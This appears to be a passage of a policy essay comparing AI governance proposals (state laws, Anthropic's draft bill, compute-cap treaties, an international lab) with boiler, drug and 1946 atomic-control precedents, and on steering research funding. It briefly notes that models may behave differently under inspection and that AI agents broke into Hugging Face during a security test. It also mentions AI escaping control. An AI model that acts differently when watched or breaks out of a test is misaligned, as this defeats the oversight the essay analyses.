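These laws impose outside control over disclosure but leave much of the substance to self-regulation. Under SB 53, a company must follow the framework it publishes, but it writes that framework itself and can change it if it publishes its reasons. California can punish a company for violating its framework but cannot use the law to require a stricter one.

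Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, defends this as the right approach for 2025, when nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He thinks the dangers are now clear enough for binding rules. His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The framework his company published alongside the essay is milder. Developers would test their own models, publish a risk report at least every six months, and hire a qualified evaluator to review it. They could release a model without waiting for that review. An agency could then fine them or stop further releases if it found a violation, such as an unqualified evaluator or a finding that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

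The framework suggests that lawmakers might prevent abuse by forbidding the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. That would protect companies from a vindictive official, but it would also leave the agency unable to act if its experts saw a danger that both the company and the evaluator had missed.

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that under the bill evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill did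 not mention the harm of leaving it in use. The bill would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could block only models that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

The draft bill puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas drug approval puts it on the company. If the evidence left a judge exactly undecided about whether a product was dangerous, a drug would stay off the market but an AI model would stay in use. The word "imminent" also fits a leaking chemical plant better than an AI system that might escape control in two years.

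Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, although "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the procedure to emergency orders against unsafe workplaces. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) answers that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, unlike most workplace dangers, and that even workplace law lets officials get a temporary order before the employer can contest it. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and defend the decision in court afterwards. If the court hears the case quickly, that sequence seems better for a hosted service, because customers can do without it for a few weeks. Anthropic's fear of abuse was also reasonable, four months after the Commerce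 Department's order. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised to revise the bill.

Amodei went well beyond the draft in November. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Companies would assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government could block either step as well as a public release. Mowshowitz quotes him as wanting federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.

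| | Who checks the developer's work | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | The developer, which must publish its methods | A court, under general law |
| Illinois law | An independent auditor, from 2028 | A court, under general law |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | A qualified outside evaluator | An agency, or a court at its request |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | An evaluator that certifies itself | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |
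| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Government or licensed testers, and evaluators inside the company | Government, before or after release |

Even the November principles do not require full prior approval. The speed limit, Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days, comes closest, because it applies whether or not anyone has found a fault. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. The delay is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

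### Where boilers and drugs are poor guides

The 1852 inspectors had a test that everyone could understand, but no similar test exists for AI, partly for statistical reasons. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. To rule out a failure rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. At that rate, a model that answers a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

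Computers can run millions of trials, but the trials have to resemble real use. Unlike a boiler, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected.

Lifland therefore thinks that, given the state of the science, officials who block models will have to make disputed judgments. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can check such a limit, like the old ceiling of 110 pounds per square inch on boiler pressure, without knowing whether a particular system is safe. But computing power is a much cruder guide to danger than pressure is to a boiler's strength, so the limit would slow harmless research along with the dangerous kind.

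Boilers and drugs are mostly harmless until somebody uses them, so regulation can wait until the product is ready, but an AI model can do damage while its developer is still working on it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test at the time, and a licensing scheme would require more tests of that kind. Thieves might also steal a model before its release, or its developer might use it to build a more dangerous one.

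Drug law offers a partial answer, because the FDA also controls experiments on people. A company usually tries a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on hundreds of patients and then on thousands, and can stop if something goes wrong. Regulators could similarly require an AI developer to get permission to train a model, then to use it internally, then to offer it to a few customers and finally to sell it to everyone. But before training there is no model to test, so officials would have to judge the developer's security, staff and forecasts, much as the steamboat inspectors licensed engineers as well as testing boilers.

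The third difference concerns recall. In 1937 federal inspectors went from pharmacy to pharmacy and recovered nearly all of the 240 gallons of Massengill's elixir that patients had not already drunk. A model that runs only on its maker's computers is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic showed when it switched off Fable 5. But some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, no authority can recover every copy, and users can often train away the safeguards. The same applies to a stolen model. An authority might therefore reasonably let a company sell access to a model but forbid it to publish the weights, and require strong security before training begins.

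## Taking the technology out of private hands

A licence leaves a dangerous technology with the people who want to use it, and inspectors must check whether those people keep to its terms. In January 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. They concluded that inspection alone could not control it, and that nations and companies should give up the dangerous parts of atomic work.

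The group's chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Oppenheimer was its physicist, and the other three members were executives of Monsanto, General Electric and the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. The five disagreed widely at first but were unanimous after seven weeks. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan. Historians usually call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, who chaired the committee that appointed the group.

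### Why inspection was not enough

Atomic power and atomic bombs require the same ore and much of the same machinery. If a country may run reactors as long as it promises not to make bombs, an inspector who finds a reactor has learned nothing about the country's intentions. Inspectors would have to check every stage from mine to weapon for missing material. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* gives an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single plant that separates the explosive form of uranium. They would have to check on people of every rank as well as on meters and accounts. Countries would resent the foreign inspectors, and fear that others were cheating would give each country a reason to cheat first.

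The consultants therefore wanted to ban nations and their citizens from taking the shared steps. An international Atomic Development Authority would take them on everyone's behalf.

Suppose that countries own 100 uranium mines and one secretly supplies a bomb programme. If their mining is lawful, an inspector who comes across a mine has only a 1 per cent chance of having found that one. But if the authority owns every lawful mine, anyone who opens another is breaking the law and probably has a reason to hide it. The consultants called such a mine a "red light" because nobody would have to wait to see what happened to the ore.

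Their other example was the plutonium pile, an early kind of reactor. Its heat can generate electricity, and the plutonium it produces can go into a bomb. If only the authority may build piles, anyone else who starts to build one has broken the rule, whatever they say it is for.

The plan left as much as possible to countries and companies, including medical uses of radioactive materials, research reactors and a supposedly safe type of power plant. The authority would spread its own plants around the world. It could not defend a plant against the host country, but if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar ones on theirs. The consultants thought the country that seized the plants would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

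### Why the police had to be builders

The consultants also argued that an authority with only police powers would soon know too little to recognise new dangers. The uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were so large and used so much electricity that such plants were hard to hide. The consultants pointed out that this was "not a law of nature", and that whoever guarded against atomic war had to be the first to know of a better method. Engineers did later develop gas centrifuges, which separate uranium in much smaller buildings with far less power, and Pakistan used them to make material for bombs.

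The consultants also expected a pure police force to have trouble recruiting good scientists, who would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith. They feared the job would instead attract the sort of man who had once joined squads enforcing Prohibition. They therefore wanted the authority to design reactors, look for ore and even do research on atomic explosives.

History gives this claim only partial support. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites but does not build reactors, regularly visited Iraq in the 1980s and missed a secret bomb programme. But its inspectors had access mainly to what Iraq had declared, and more expertise would not have got them into undeclared sites.

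### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, he kept the international authority and added punishments for violators, which no country could veto. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch also said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working.

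Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls. He insisted on keeping the veto. According to a press report of the time, *Soviet’s Proposal*, he wanted each nation to punish violators within its own borders.

Either order of steps would have left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to the authority while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. The two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma. The authority could have got them out of it, but they had to agree to the plan before the authority could exist.

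The Soviet position shifted slightly. In November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers. But the inspection would have operated within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission adopted Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could veto the proposals in the Security Council.

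Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin began a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Nobody ever set up the authority, so the episode does not show whether the idea would have worked. It is better evidence of how hard it is to create such an authority when one rival is ahead and the other expects to catch up.

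### Eight years of state monopoly

While international negotiations continued, the United States took atomic energy out of private hands at home. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made it a crime for anyone but the new Atomic Energy Commission to own a plant that could produce fissionable material, the plutonium or enriched uranium used in bombs. All such material became the property of the commission, which had to compensate any private owners. The law exempted research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private companies also continued to run the government's plants under contract, as General Electric did at the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State.

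The act kept the bomb away from American companies but not from the American government, whose stockpile grew from about ten bombs in 1946 to more than 30,000 about twenty years later. The consultants had also planned to take the bomb out of the hands of national governments, which by their reasoning mattered more.

In 1954 Congress allowed private industry back into nuclear energy. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes the change mainly to fear that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned of a "nuclear power race" and said that countries in need of energy would drift towards the Soviet Union if the Soviets won. Companies could now own reactors under licence, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The commission had to make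 weapons, promote the new industry and keep it safe, and these three jobs proved incompatible.

The companies had asked for access to technical information, but most were in no hurry to build, because profits were a distant prospect and accidents were possible. By August 1955 only five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for plants, and even that was more than the commission had expected. So it took more than private ambition to break the monopoly. The government invited industry in, largely because of its rivalry with other governments.

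### A precedent about nations

Advocates of outside control over AI builders often look back to 1946, but the consultants then blamed national rivalry, which they called "the heart of the difficulty". They hardly discussed whether profit or ambition makes builders reckless, and three of the five worked for large companies.

Their argument therefore supports the premise that competitors who show restraint fall behind, but not the premises about private gain and biased judgment. It also counts against the simplest way of taking AI out of private hands, which is for one government to seize it, because a government that owned all the AI laboratories in its territory would still be racing other governments.

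The consultants also did not show that inspection must fail inside a single country. A government can search a company's offices, question its staff under oath and put its directors in prison, but nobody could have done that to the Soviet Union. Licensing American AI developers might work reasonably well, and the consultants' objection would apply only when the United States and China tried to inspect each other.

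### A joint international laboratory

The closest AI equivalent of the Atomic Development Authority is a single laboratory owned by many countries. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI at human level). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban all other development. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues also explicitly revived the 1946 idea of international control.

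A joint laboratory would have the main advantages the consultants wanted. Its staff would understand the technology because they would be building it, and they would have no reason to hurry because they would have no rival. Any large training run elsewhere would be a warning sign.

But the consultants' protection against seizure does not work for AI. A country that seized a reactor would still have needed a year or more to make bombs, while one that seized a data centre holding a finished superintelligence might be able to use it the same day. In 1946 the consultants proposed giving other countries similar plants, but giving every country a copy of the superintelligence would spread the danger that the laboratory was supposed to contain.

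Such a laboratory might also be a target. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* argues that no existing institution could house such a system without inviting immediate attack. The system would threaten every adversary of whoever controlled it, or everyone if it were out of control. Joint ownership would reassure only members who trusted the arrangement, not countries outside it or members who suspected that the host had a back door.

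The last problem is that an international laboratory might not know how to make superintelligence safe either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues raise this objection in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They would first halt work on superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and they suggest a globally monitored project as one of the conditions for eventually lifting the halt.

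### Nationalisation

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. It would have given the leading companies long government contracts rather than taken them over. Advocates of outside control usually want government involvement to restrain the race to AGI.

The US government could legally take over AI companies, because the Fifth Amendment lets it take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. Taking control of atomic technology in 1946 was cheap because the government had paid for the plants and already owned nearly everything that mattered. But private investors have paid for most of AI. Buying four companies worth $1 trillion each would cost more than half of what the federal government spends in a year.

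Nationalisation would remove the shareholders' gain and stop American companies racing one another. How much safer that would make the world depends on how the race with other countries changes. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, if four American teams and one Chinese team have an enmity of 0.4, µ is 1 and nobody knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the four American teams merge and enmity stays the same, the chance falls to zero. But if turning the contest into one between two governments raises enmity to 1, the chance returns to 50 per cent.

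Nor would public ownership remove private technological ambition, which Oppenheimer had described among scientists in a government programme.

### A treaty against dangerous training

A treaty could also forbid the most dangerous work to everyone, without giving it to an international laboratory or a state. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of this kind. Scher and colleagues' draft of November 2025 is much more detailed. It sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train a model:

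- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, training is illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors must both be on site and give written approval.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, anyone may train a model without asking.

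To make the limits enforceable, countries would have 120 days to put every large group of AI chips into declared, monitored sites. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so an unmonitored hobbyist could not easily do anything illegal. The treaty would take dangerous training out of private hands, but data centres could stay privately owned and companies could go on selling access to existing models.

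The definitions include a version of the 1946 red light. If someone develops AI without authorisation and breaks the limits, the parties are to assume that the aim is superintelligence. An inspector who found an illegal training run would not have to prove what it was for, just as nobody would have had to prove what an illegal mine was for.

The draft departs from the consultants' second claim, however, because its technical body would not build advanced AI. It would have to keep up by watching medium-sized training runs, testing the resulting models and reviewing research that the treaty allows under supervision. Scher and colleagues say this would keep it only "somewhat" up to date. That might be enough if the treaty stopped research elsewhere, since inspectors need to know only as much as the people trying to evade them. But a secret programme would be the one place where knowledge was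 still advancing, which is what the consultants had feared.

The draft also drops Baruch's demand that no country be able to veto action against itself. The United States and China would run the council that governs the treaty, and it could act only when both agreed. If one cheated, the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services and its own means of stopping the work. Both would find such a treaty easier to sign, but it would be harder to enforce against the two countries that matter most.

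### Uranium, chips, ideas and weights

All these schemes need something an inspector can find and count. For the consultants, this was uranium. They knew that it was the only natural substance able to sustain a chain reaction, that rich deposits occurred in relatively few places, and that new discoveries were unlikely to change this. They called such facts "firm anchor points" and wanted a system that would remain valid for a decade or two.

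| | Can inspectors count it? | How hard is it to copy? | What weakens control over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium | Yes, by weight | Impossible | New deposits, smaller separation plants |
| AI chips | Yes, in large clusters | Very hard, since few factories can make them | Algorithms that need fewer chips |
| Algorithms | No | Easy, for a skilled reader | Each new discovery |
| Model weights | Only while there are few copies | Trivial | Theft and publication |

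Chips are the best substitute. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors might also be able to tell training from ordinary use, because training needs much faster connections between chips. A data centre with slow connections could run a model for customers but could not train a large one efficiently.

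But unlike uranium, which matters because of physics, chips matter because of the way people currently build AI. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, as it has recently, a task that takes 16 chips today will take one chip in about two and a half years. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation sevenfold.

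They conclude that counting chips will work only if countries also restrict research. Their treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, better AI chips and ways of training models across many small sites. Research on specific uses such as medicine could continue. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted work, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and employment monitoring.

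The 1946 consultants would have liked this part of the plan least. They thought that any attempt to bar the spirit of inquiry was doomed, and that such attempts had led to "Gestapo, inquisitions, wars". But even they would have let only the authority do research on atomic explosives. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it comes into existence, even if a private citizen discovers it. Governments can therefore restrict a narrow field of research. But someone who learns a much more efficient way to train AI may need only computers that are already in the office to use it, with no equivalent of the uranium that a bomb requires.

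Weights are the hardest of the four to control once they are public. In mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above the draft's upper limit, many of them with published weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a pocket-sized drive. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to retrain an old model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, but would not try to recover existing copies. They justified this partly by their impression, in August 2025, that existing models could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. Companies now rely on their models for much of that research, so inspectors would also have to check what permitted models were doing. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be much harder than detecting new training.

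### Whether the comparison holds

*Silicon Sovereigns* gives the standard objection to the nuclear analogy: nuclear energy consists of well-defined techniques that use specific materials, unevenly distributed around the world, while AI is a loose family of methods that run on hardware with many other uses. This objection is right about AI in general but less convincing about the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips from very few suppliers. The consultants also faced a technology whose peaceful and dangerous uses overlapped, and their argument started from that overlap. The analogy's real weakness is that better algorithms could make the chips matter less, perhaps within a few years.

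Another objection is that the consultants were wrong to dismiss inspection, because countries eventually adopted something close to the system the consultants had rejected. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries promised not to build bombs but kept their own reactors, which the IAEA inspects. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats this system and the ban on chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for controlling AI. On that view, a treaty with good inspectors would be enough without a world laboratory.

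The record of nuclear non-proliferation is impressive but includes failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs, and North Korea signed it and then left. The world has survived these failures because a new nuclear state does not automatically start a war. Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so they need a system that never fails. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller, or that the world could recover from a first escape, could accept the nuclear record as good enough.

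AI may be easier to control than the bomb in one important way. A bomb does what its owner wants, and Stalin had good reasons to want one. Leaders who believed that a superintelligence could escape their control would have less reason to want one, so negotiating a treaty on AI might be a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating as long as the others do too.

Few of the people who would have to act are convinced yet. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with measures such as sharing information. Lifland names their draft treaty as one of two possible models for the international deal the AI Futures Project wants, but Amodei rejects a complete pause.

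The country that is behind also has reason to object to any freeze. In October 1946 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. A Chinese negotiator could make a similar complaint about the draft, since American companies would keep their better models while nobody could train new ones. The Americans would have their own complaint, because they would give up the chance to extend their lead.

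Inspection could shrink that lead. Acheson's committee estimated that the secrets the United States would have to reveal during the first negotiations might save a rival one year out of five. Scher and colleagues put the American lead in AI at only about six months, and the inspectors they propose would see the code and data behind every monitored training run. Losing the lead would matter little if the treaty held, but if it collapsed, the United States would again be competing with a rival that had studied its methods.

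## Directing innovation toward the public interest

A licence or a treaty can stop people from building a dangerous machine, but it doesn't make anyone build a safer one. A government can also choose what gets built, for example by paying for research on batteries. This is harder in one respect than banning something harmful like leaded petrol, because the government has to back something that may not exist yet.

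The case for steering innovation is that markets set the direction of research as well as its speed. Innovators keep only a small share of the value they create, and if that share is larger for some technologies than for others, research will flow to the technologies where it is larger. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) gives several reasons why the result may not be what society would choose. Some technologies harm third parties, and some sell at much higher markups than others. Researchers may also crowd into whatever their colleagues find exciting. He thinks many in computing admire programs that match human abilities more than they admire tools that help people.

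Acemoglu estimates that companies selling treatments for people who are already ill charge 170 per cent more than their marginal cost, while companies in prevention charge 46 per cent more. From that difference alone, he calculates that the best ratio of curative to preventive technology is less than half the actual one, and that patients lose the equivalent of 5 or 6 per cent of health care as a result. He puts the loss from too much automation at about 1 per cent of consumption. He calls these figures suggestive, and the estimates of markups are especially rough. An AI company deciding between a more capable model and a better way to control it has a similar incentive to choose the more capable model, since customers pay for capability and can rarely see the control.

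### Whether anyone can plan science

J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and Marxist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1939) that capitalist countries spent too little on science and directed too much of it toward profit and war. He wanted scientists to plan research around human needs, and he admired the Soviet Union for attempting this.

The chemist Michael Polanyi visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and came back alarmed. Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, counts the trip among his reasons for opposing Bernal. Polanyi's best-known statement of the case against directing science, *The Republic of Science* (1962), compares research to a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a separate share of the pieces, few will fit together. The work goes fastest when everyone can see the whole puzzle and looks for the next piece that has become possible. A manager who directed every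 move would slow the group to the speed of one mind. This argument is close to Friedrich Hayek's about the dispersed knowledge that markets use. Polanyi called the aim of guiding science toward social benefit "impossible and indeed nonsensical".

In January 1945, neither Polanyi nor Bertrand Russell could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity when asked on a BBC programme. Within months, the first atomic bomb had released energy in accordance with E = mc². If two such people could not foresee this use forty years after the theory appeared, no planner could have commissioned the theory for that purpose.

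The example also counts against Polanyi. Although nobody could have planned relativity, the American government planned the bomb and built it within a few years once physicists understood fission. Polanyi excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument, and much of the work on AI takes place there. He also accepted that an authority could stop a whole branch of science, as the Soviet Union had done with genetics: "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it". On that view, a ban on dangerous AI research might succeed, while an order to find a way of controlling superintelligence would fail. Whether he is right about such an order depends on whether control is now an engineering problem, as the bomb was in 1942, or still needs a discovery that nobody can foresee.

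Americans had a similar dispute over who should direct public research money. During World War II, Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, introduced bills for a national science agency that would answer to elected officials and spread its grants across the country. Kevles's *Changed Partnership* lists Kilgore's aims, which include pollution control, help for small businesses and cheap electricity for rural areas. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, replied in 1945 with *Science, the Endless Frontier*. He wanted public money to go to the best basic research, and he wanted a part-time board of scientists to oversee it and appoint their own director.

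In 1947 Congress passed a bill along the lines Bush had proposed, but President Truman vetoed it because it showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes", as Mazuzan (1994) recounts in *The National Science Foundation*. Under the compromise of 1950, the president appoints both the director and the board of the National Science Foundation. Its first real budget was $3.5 million, whereas Bush had proposed $33.5 million for the first year. By then the Navy, the Atomic Energy Commission and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) were paying for most basic research. These agencies, which had their own purposes, had started directing science while Bush and Kilgore's supporters argued over who should do so.

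The NIH now combines the two positions by having politicians choose the problems and scientists choose the research. Congress sets a budget for each of its institutes, most of which study a disease or a part of the body. Committees of scientists then rank the applications, and each institute pays for them in order until its money runs out. A legislature could fund work on AI control in the same way. Polanyi's jigsaw argument would have much less force against this arrangement, because officials would not tell researchers which piece to place next.

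### Power and public investment

Acemoglu and his fellow economist Simon Johnson take a more political view in *Power and Progress* (2023). They argue that whoever holds power decides the direction of technology, usually while believing that everyone will benefit. Better mills and farming methods raised output in medieval Europe, but lords and the Church took most of the gain. In the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, factories produced far more while workers' real wages hardly rose. Wages grew later, when new industries needed more workers and those workers had unions and, eventually, votes.

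Acemoglu and Johnson think today's AI companies are repeating the early pattern by putting too much effort into replacing and monitoring workers. They propose subsidies for tools that make workers more useful, a tax on digital advertising and stronger organisations to oppose the companies. They worry about jobs and democracy rather than extinction, but their account of how a small group's vision becomes everybody's future applies to the risk of extinction too.

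It is often hard to predict which tools will help workers. The number of clerks in American banks rose for decades after cash machines arrived, because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Yet the machines had looked certain to replace clerks. And if the powerful shape technology to suit themselves, a government that directs innovation may also serve its own aims, which could include surveillance and weapons.

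The economist Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments have often made the riskiest early investments in new technology, with private investors following later. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which depends on the internet, satellite positioning, touchscreens and voice recognition, all of which public money helped develop. She thinks the public should therefore share in the profits as well as the losses.

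Her case for this rests partly on two American loans. The government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011, and lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early in 2013. Taxpayers bore the loss on Solyndra but earned only interest on the Tesla loan. The government would have received rights to about 3 million Tesla shares only if the company had failed to repay on time. If it had received those rights regardless, they would have been worth roughly a quarter of a billion dollars when Tesla repaid, or nearly half the Solyndra loss.

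Critics see Solyndra as a typical case of officials picking a loser. Acemoglu agrees that there are many such failures, and he cites evidence that China's recent industrial policy did not make its firms more productive. Like Mazzucato, he thinks the market's direction needs correcting, but he doubts that governments innovate as well as companies do. He would rather governments tax or subsidise according to measurable harms and benefits, so that officials don't have to guess which firm or design will succeed. He also reports that open-ended Defense Department contracts have produced more successful innovations than traditional ones.

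Others object that Mazzucato gives the state too much credit. The Pentagon paid for satellite positioning to guide its forces, not to develop smartphones. Her history is good evidence that public money can lead to valuable inventions, but weaker evidence that officials can get the invention they want.

### How an early lead grows

Public funding might not need to be permanent, because research tends to build on itself. Suppose a team can work on either the usual AI design or a safer one that people can correct more easily. A year's work improves a design by 10 per cent, and the better the design is, the more an improvement earns. At the start, an advance in the usual design earns $10 million and one in the safer design earns $5 million, only because more work has gone into the usual design. The team therefore chooses the usual design. A year later, the next advance in that design would earn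 $11 million, while one in the safer design would still earn $5 million.

Suppose the government pays just enough to make the safer design equally attractive, and the team switches. The subsidy costs $5 million in the first year, $4.5 million in the second and less each year after that.

| | Next advance in the usual design earns | Next advance in the safer design earns |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 million | $5 million |
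| After five years without a subsidy | $16.1 million | $5 million |
| After eight years with a subsidy from the start | $10 million | $10.7 million |

After eight years the team prefers the safer design even without the subsidy, so the government can end it after spending about $23 million. If the government waits five years to start, it has to pay the subsidy for 13 years, at a total cost of about $87 million.

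Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, worked out the theory for clean and dirty energy and also found that delay is expensive. A temporary policy is enough if the two technologies are close substitutes, as wind and coal would be if wind power were easy to store. If clean energy can only partly replace dirty energy, the policy has to be permanent. If each needs the other, only an end to growth prevents environmental disaster.

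A safer design that did the same job as the usual one would be a close substitute for it. But much safety research is more like work on car brakes, which are useless without a car and must improve as cars get faster. A method for detecting deception in AI models is useless without the models and may stop working on the next generation. Public support for this research would have to continue for as long as the models kept improving.

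There is good evidence that past research on a technology leads to more research on it. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change*, by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, studied car patents in 80 countries and found this pattern for both clean and dirty engines. It also found that firms did more clean research when fuel prices, including tax, were higher.

But the pull of past research may be too weak for a temporary subsidy to have a permanent effect. In Acemoglu's 2023 model, one technology's lead over another keeps growing only if the strength of this pull, multiplied by how easily one can replace the other, exceeds 1. His main estimates for automation, medicine and cars run from 0 to about 0.5. At those values, research returns to its old balance after a subsidy ends, because the neglected technology becomes more profitable to improve. AI may be different, but a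 government should not count on being able to end a subsidy after eight years.

### Protective technologies first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Governments might, for example, develop fast ways of making vaccines before the tools for engineering a plague become common. The order can matter even if every technology arrives in the end. If a dangerous ability is four years away and the defence against it is six years away, research that brings the defence forward by two years closes the gap just as delaying the dangerous ability by two years would, without requiring anyone to stop work.

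Speeding up protective work while slowing the risky technology would be better than doing either alone. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives two reasons to introduce a technology slowly. Doing so allows time to learn whether the technology is harmful, and it allows time for protective work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that safety researchers use AI in their own work. If models improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation before a more capable one replaces it.

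*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) acknowledges that countries would find it hard to coordinate a slowdown of every risky technology. It argues that delaying AI by an extra year might still be worthwhile, but delaying it by centuries would not, because the benefit of further safety research would shrink and other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, might arrive in the meantime.

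Sorting technologies into dangerous and protective ones is also difficult. An AI system that finds flaws in software helps both a hospital repairing its computers and a criminal trying to break into them. Its effect depends on who gets it first and how fast they can act, so a funder who wanted to favour defence might have to pay for repairing the flaws as well as finding them.

### What public research money has produced

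The clearest American test of a large, temporary programme is the wartime research office that Bush ran. It spent roughly half a billion dollars on contracts for radar, medicine and other military needs, then closed in 1947. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used records of the inventions it funded to compare places and technologies that received more of the money with those that received less. Those that received more were still producing more patents in the 1970s, and American invention as a whole had shifted towards the fields the office had supported. These findings are more favourable to temporary subsidies than Acemoglu's estimates are. However, the armed forces kept funding similar research throughout the Cold War, so the wartime contracts may not explain the whole effect.

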